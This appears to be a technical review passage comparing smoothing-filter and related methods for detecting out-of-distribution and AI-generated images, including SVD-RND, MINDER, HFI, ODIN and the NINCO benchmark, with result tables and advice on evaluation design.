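Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, found that blur can make images look more familiar to an OOD detector. They studied random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks and no class labels. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the training images. For a new image x, the uncertainty score is

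‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

where f is the predictor and g the target. The predictor has practised only on familiar images, so its error should be larger on unfamiliar ones.

The predictor's average error on CIFAR-10 test images was 5.63 × 10⁻⁵. Blurring the images lowered the error to 5.19 × 10⁻⁵, although the predictor had never trained on blurred images. Adding random noise raised the error. A VQ-VAE, a generative model, also assigned a higher likelihood to blurred images than to the originals.

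The same bias may explain a known failure on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, RND had an AUROC of 0.21 on SVHN, so it usually rated a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph. House numbers, like blurred photographs, have large, plain areas and little fine detail.

#### Teaching the detector to reject blur

Choi and Chung's remedy, SVD-RND, uses blurred copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar images. They blur each colour channel using singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a 32×32 channel as a weighted sum of up to 32 simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. They then discard the patterns with the smallest weights, which removes detail. In one setting they discard 28 of the 32 patterns.

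They then add a second random target network. The predictor has to match the first target, g₀, on the original images and the second, g₁, on the blurred ones:

minimise Σ ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖² + Σ ‖f(x_blur) − g₁(x_blur)‖²

At test time, the score is only the distance between the predictor's output and g₀'s. If an image resembles the blurred copies, the predictor's output moves closer to g₁'s, which increases that distance. SVD-RND never filters the test image, so it does not compare outputs before and after smoothing.

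The table shows the share of OOD images detected at a false positive rate of 5%, with every image resized to 32×32. LSUN contains scenes, TinyImageNet contains 200 ImageNet classes and CelebA contains faces. The last column uses rotated copies instead of blurred ones.

| Familiar images | OOD images | RND alone | Gaussian-blurred copies | SVD-blurred copies | Rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
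| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.8% | 47.4% | 96.9% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 76.2% | 80.3% | 95.6% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 73.6% | 73.8% | 95.2% | 30.8% |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.1% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 71.1% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 26.4% | 92.6% | 66.9% |
| LSUN | SVHN | 1.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 34.1% |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 17.6% | 62.1% | 27.8% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
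| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 23.1% | 45.5% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

Gaussian blur helped in every row, but in most rows it helped much less than SVD blur. It raised detection of SVHN from almost nothing to over 98% for three of the four familiar datasets. But with TinyImageNet as the familiar data, it caught only 26.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while SVD blur caught 92.6%, so the gain depends heavily on how the detail is removed. On faces against CIFAR-10, rotated copies did slightly better than blurred ones, so blur is not always the best way to make unfamiliar examples.

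Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using the first 1,000 images of each OOD test set, which an operator would not have in advance. They also tested a rule that uses only the training images. The rule measures detail by the entropy of an image's normalised SVD weights, which is high when many patterns contribute to the image. With four sets of blurred copies, the blur for each set is the amount that brings the average entropy closest to that set's target, which is 50%, 62.5%, 75% or 87.5% of the original.

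This rule kept most of the improvement over plain RND without using OOD images for tuning. On CIFAR-10, it detected 94% to 96% of the images in each of the three OOD sets, close to the tuned results. On TinyImageNet, it detected 88.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.6% with tuning. With only three sets of blurred copies, some rates were up to 14 points lower than with four.

These are good results for training with blur, but they provide little evidence about comparing a classifier's outputs before and after filtering a test image. If anything, they suggest that a detector can rate a blurred image as more normal than a sharp one.

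### Generated images and the direction of the change

Work on AI-generated images is closer to the comparison method because it filters each test image. These images are OOD in the sense that they come from a different source, though they may show familiar objects. A classifier can correctly label a generated image of a dog, so an operator has to decide whether such an image should raise an alarm.

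The detector in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* blurs an image with a 3×3 Gaussian kernel and flags the image if its DINOv2 features change too much. The blur is mild, since the centre pixel keeps 52% of the weight at σ = 0.55. On 16 sets of generated or edited faces from the DF40 collection, the average AUROC was 0.87, against 0.73 when random noise replaced the blur. On GenImage, which compares ImageNet photographs with the output of eight generators, blur scored 0.54 and noise 0.81.

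The paper also tested a much simpler score that uses no network, the total change that the blur makes to the pixels. This score roughly measures how much fine detail an image contains.

| Generator | Images | AUROC, pixel change | AUROC, DINOv2 feature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabDiff | Faces | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| ADM | General | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| VQDM | General | 0.22 | 0.81 |

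CollabDiff's faces nearly always contained more fine detail than real ones, while images from ADM and VQDM usually contained less than real photographs. Feature change was less affected by this reversal, but not for every generator. Its AUROC on GLIDE, another generator in GenImage, was 0.30, so a rule that flags large changes would have flagged real photographs more often than GLIDE's images.

A small change in filter strength can also make detection much worse. On images from Midjourney 6, the AUROC was 0.89 at σ = 0.45, 0.79 at σ = 0.55 and 0.48 at σ = 0.65. Over the same range, the AUROC for HeyGen, which makes talking-head videos, rose from 0.88 to 0.92, so no single setting in that range was best for both.

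The method fails when only part of the picture is fake, with an average AUROC of 0.53 on face swaps and 0.55 on reenactments. The features describe the whole image, so a large unaltered area can hide a local change. JPEG compression also weakened the blur signal, as it did for Kim and colleagues' attacked deepfakes.

#### Taking the smaller change instead of the larger

For attacked images, Xu and colleagues apply several filters and keep the largest score. Keeping the smallest score worked best for generated images. The MINDER detector measures how much an image's features change under blur and under random noise, and keeps the smaller change.

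| Score | AUROC on DF40 faces | AUROC on GenImage |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Blur alone | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Larger of the two | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.85 | 0.79 |

According to the paper, a real image tends to be stable under at least one of the two disturbances, so the smaller change is low for real images and higher for generated ones. The strengths of the two disturbances have to be balanced, because otherwise the same one always produces the smaller change. Anyone adapting the comparison method to OOD images should therefore test the minimum change as well as the maximum.

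#### Filtering before an autoencoder

*HFI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines a filter with the autoencoder from an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct images made by such generators well, while photographs lose some fine detail. An earlier detector, AEROBLADE, therefore flags images with a low reconstruction error as generated.

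Plain backgrounds are also easy to reconstruct, which misleads AEROBLADE. It struggled to tell real photographs of jack-o'-lanterns, many of them against a plain background, from some generated ones. HFI (high-frequency influence) reduces this effect by subtracting the error for a blurred copy:

HFI(x) = d(x, AE(x)) − d(F(x), AE(F(x)))

Here AE is the autoencoder, F is a 3×3 Gaussian blur with σ = 0.8, and d is a learned measure of visual difference. A plain background contributes about equally to both terms, so it largely cancels out and leaves the part of the error due to fine detail.

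HFI flags images with a low score, so a large drop in error after filtering is a sign of a real photograph. For the ten Stable Diffusion images on which AEROBLADE did worst, the reconstruction error averaged 0.029, but the HFI score averaged −0.011 because blurring had made those images harder to reconstruct.

HFI raised the average AUROC on GenImage from 0.90 to 0.95 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, and from 0.78 to 0.90 with the autoencoder of Kandinsky, a different generator. Results were much weaker for some commercial generators whose autoencoders are not public, such as DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. HFI also performed worse under heavy JPEG compression or cropping.

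Choi and colleagues also compared filters. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, averaged over GenImage's eight generators.

| Filter, 3×3 | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (AEROBLADE) | 0.894 |
| Gaussian | 0.966 |
| Plain average | 0.964 |
| Median | 0.954 |
| Bilateral | 0.901 |

The Gaussian, plain average and median filters gave similar results. The bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, added almost nothing. This suggests that the useful signal lies partly in edges. A local Wiener filter, which Choi and colleagues did not test, also preserves edges and might do poorly for the same reason. Larger kernels did not help, and a 7×7 kernel with σ = 1.4 did worse than a 3×3 one.

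Neither blur-based detector uses an ordinary classifier's output. Their results show that the response to a mild blur can reveal where an image came from, but they don't show that it can reveal an unfamiliar object in a real photograph.

### Which frequencies separate familiar from OOD images

Smoothing may remove the detail that best distinguishes OOD images. Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, split images into frequency bands and gave a trained network one band at a time. For each band, they measured how much the network's features differed between CIFAR-100 images and several OOD sets. Middle and high frequencies separated the two groups better than low frequencies did. This held for four training methods.

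This finding is a problem for a detector that examines only the filtered image, because a blur keeps mainly the bands that least separate OOD images from clean ones. The comparison method could in principle benefit from the finding, because it uses the outputs for both the original and the filtered image, and the difference between them depends on the detail that the filter removed. But the method works only if OOD images change more under smoothing than clean ones, and a difference in features does not imply that they do.

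A weakness of the test is that a picture reduced to one frequency band looks nothing like the network's training images, so its features may be a poor guide to how the network uses that band in a normal photograph. Cheng and colleagues say the test does not prove that high frequencies are useful everywhere.

They then tested adding fine detail instead of removing it. They converted each image to greyscale, subtracted a Gaussian-blurred copy, and gave the absolute difference to the network as a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. After retraining the network, they scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average relative to the features' usual spread.

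On CIFAR-100, the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false positive rate fell from 33.4% to 25.7%. Over three training runs, the averages were 31.3% and 26.4%, and the AUROC was practically the same with and without the extra channel. The choice of channel content makes the case for high frequencies weaker still:

| Fourth channel | OOD images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 33.4% |
| High-frequency detail | 25.7% |
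| Low-frequency image | 28.0% |
| Random values | 35.9% |
| High-frequency detail, shuffled | 39.5% |
| All zeros | 54.0% |

A low-frequency channel did nearly as well as the high-frequency one. A channel of zeros adds nothing to the network's calculations, so it should have performed about as well as no channel. The 20-point gap between those two suggests that training runs can differ by more than the high-frequency channel's advantage.

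Results also varied with the kind of OOD image. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the high-frequency channel reduced the share of texture images missed from 17.0% to 1.4%, but increased the share of scene images missed, from the Places dataset, from 41.2% to 52.0%. Fine detail seems to help most when the OOD images have distinctive textures. Scenes differ more in their overall content, so there is less reason to expect a smoothing filter to expose them.

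### ODIN changes the image without smoothing it

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also alters each image before scoring it, but it chooses the change to suit the classifier. It moves every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x))

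S is the largest softmax probability. ODIN's step is the reverse of FGSM, which lowers confidence in the correct label. ODIN then flags the image if S is still low after the change. It does not score the difference between the outputs before and after the change.

The step helps because it tends to raise confidence more on familiar images. Log S rises by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a confidence of 60%, with gradient sums of 200 and 50. At ε = 0.0014, log S rises by 0.28 for the familiar image and 0.07 for the unfamiliar one. Their confidences become about 79% and 64%, so a threshold can now separate them.

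To counteract softmax saturation, ODIN also divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, often 1,000, before applying the softmax. Both steps leave the network unchanged, but unlike a smoothing filter, ODIN needs full access to it and a backward pass for each image to compute the gradient.

With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the share of missed TinyImageNet crops from 34.7% to 4.3% at a 5% false positive rate. It helped far less when the OOD images closely resembled the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the share missed fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

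ODIN is no longer a strong baseline, so a smoothing detector that only matches it would be well behind current methods. In Cheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, ODIN missed 78.7% of OOD images on average, while PALM, a newer method that trains the features for OOD detection, missed 33.4%.

#### How ODIN chooses its settings

For each OOD dataset, the ODIN paper held out 1,000 images and tried 10 temperatures with 21 values of ε. It kept the pair that missed the fewest held-out OOD images at a 5% false positive rate and tested it on the rest. The main results therefore depend on the designer already having examples of the OOD images the detector will encounter.

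The paper also reports results from tuning on one kind of image and testing on another. The table gives the share of OOD images that a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 missed. iSUN is another set of scene images.

| Test images | Confidence alone | Tuned on the same kind | Tuned on LSUN crops | Tuned on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
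| TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6% | 25.5% | 32.9% | 27.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 35.0% | 17.6% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| iSUN | 40.6% | 21.3% | 28.9% | 22.8% |

Tuning on pure noise was 1.5 to 7.9 points worse than tuning on the right kind of image. But it was better than tuning on LSUN crops in every row except the one for LSUN crops, so noise is not always a bad validation set.

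### Why noise and blur are risky for tuning a filter

A filter's strength determines which details of the image survive, unlike ODIN's two settings. A light Gaussian blur removes most of the pixel-to-pixel variation in random noise but keeps most of the coarser structure that an unfamiliar object in a photograph is likely to have. A filter could therefore score very well on validation noise but do little to expose real OOD photographs.

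Mild filters barely change blurred validation images, so tuning on them may produce either a filter strong enough to damage clean images or a detector that treats a small change as the sign of an abnormal image. Either could fail on sharp photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) show in *In or Out?* how much results on synthetic and natural images can differ. They built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand to make sure it contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also made 17 "unit tests", sets of simple synthetic images such as plain black, plain white and various kinds of noise. A detector fails a unit test if it misses more than 10% of the images at a 5% false positive rate.

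Three methods based on a network's features, including Mahalanobis distance, were among the best on natural images, but each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance did well on average on natural images but missed every black, white and grey image. CLIP, used without further training, did well on the unit tests but was uncompetitive on the natural images in NINCO.

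Bitterwolf and colleagues used the synthetic images for testing, not tuning. A designer who picked a detector by its unit-test results could easily have made a poor choice for natural images. Designers should therefore set the filter strength using natural OOD images and use synthetic images as an extra check.

A smoothing detector will always fail some of these unit tests. Smoothing a uniformly black, white or grey image leaves it unchanged if the filter mirrors the image at its borders, so the score is exactly zero at every filter strength. A local Wiener filter also needs protection against dividing zero by zero, because the variance in every window is zero. A covered lens or broken camera can produce such images, so a system needs a separate check for them, such as a minimum variance across the image.

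#### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues also examined 400 random images from each of several popular OOD test sets for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that doesn't flag those images may be right, but the benchmark counts each one as a miss.

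This contamination can distort tests of filtering in particular. If blurring removes a small object of a known class from the background, the classifier's prediction may change, causing the image to be flagged as OOD. The benchmark would count this as a correct detection, although it is a false alarm because the image contains a known class.

NINCO avoids this problem and contains natural cases that should be hard for any smoothing filter. The best combination overall, a vision transformer scored with Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels. Each unfamiliar object shares its overall shape with a known class, and a light blur preserves that shape.

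### Attacked OOD images

An attacker can also add a perturbation to an OOD image so that the detector classifies it as in-distribution. A filter may remove the perturbation, but at best this restores the original image's score. If the detector would have missed the original image anyway, removing the perturbation does not help.

Diffusion-denoised smoothing is a defence for this case. It adds random Gaussian noise to several copies of the image, cleans each copy with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and pools the detector's scores. The noise masks small perturbations, and pooling limits how far a small change to the image can shift the final score. Like randomized smoothing, it doesn't blur the image. It takes far more computation than a Gaussian or median filter because every copy must pass through both the diffusion model and the detector.

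### What a direct test would look like

The basic detector applies a Gaussian, median or Wiener filter to an image, compares a classifier's outputs before and after filtering, and flags large changes. None of these experiments tests it on natural OOD images, so a designer who wants to use it for that purpose has to measure its detection rate.

A test of how well filtering exposes OOD images should include both distant and close ones. SVHN and CIFAR-100 would work for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and NINCO would work for an ImageNet classifier. Clean and OOD images also need the same resizing and file format.

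Evaluations should report the AUROC separately for each OOD set. A value well below 0.5 means that OOD images change less than clean ones, and an average over several sets would hide it. A detector could also flag unusually small changes, for example by flagging scores below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of clean scores. This is unlikely to work with L1 scores from a very confident classifier, because many clean images already score almost zero.

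The most important comparison is with the classifier's confidence on the original image, which requires no extra computation. Suppose that at a 5% false positive rate, low confidence detects 60 of 100 OOD images and filtering detects 40. If 38 of those 40 are among the 60, filtering adds only two detections. If 25 of the 40 are new, a combined detector could be worthwhile, provided its thresholds are reset to keep the total false positive rate at 5%.
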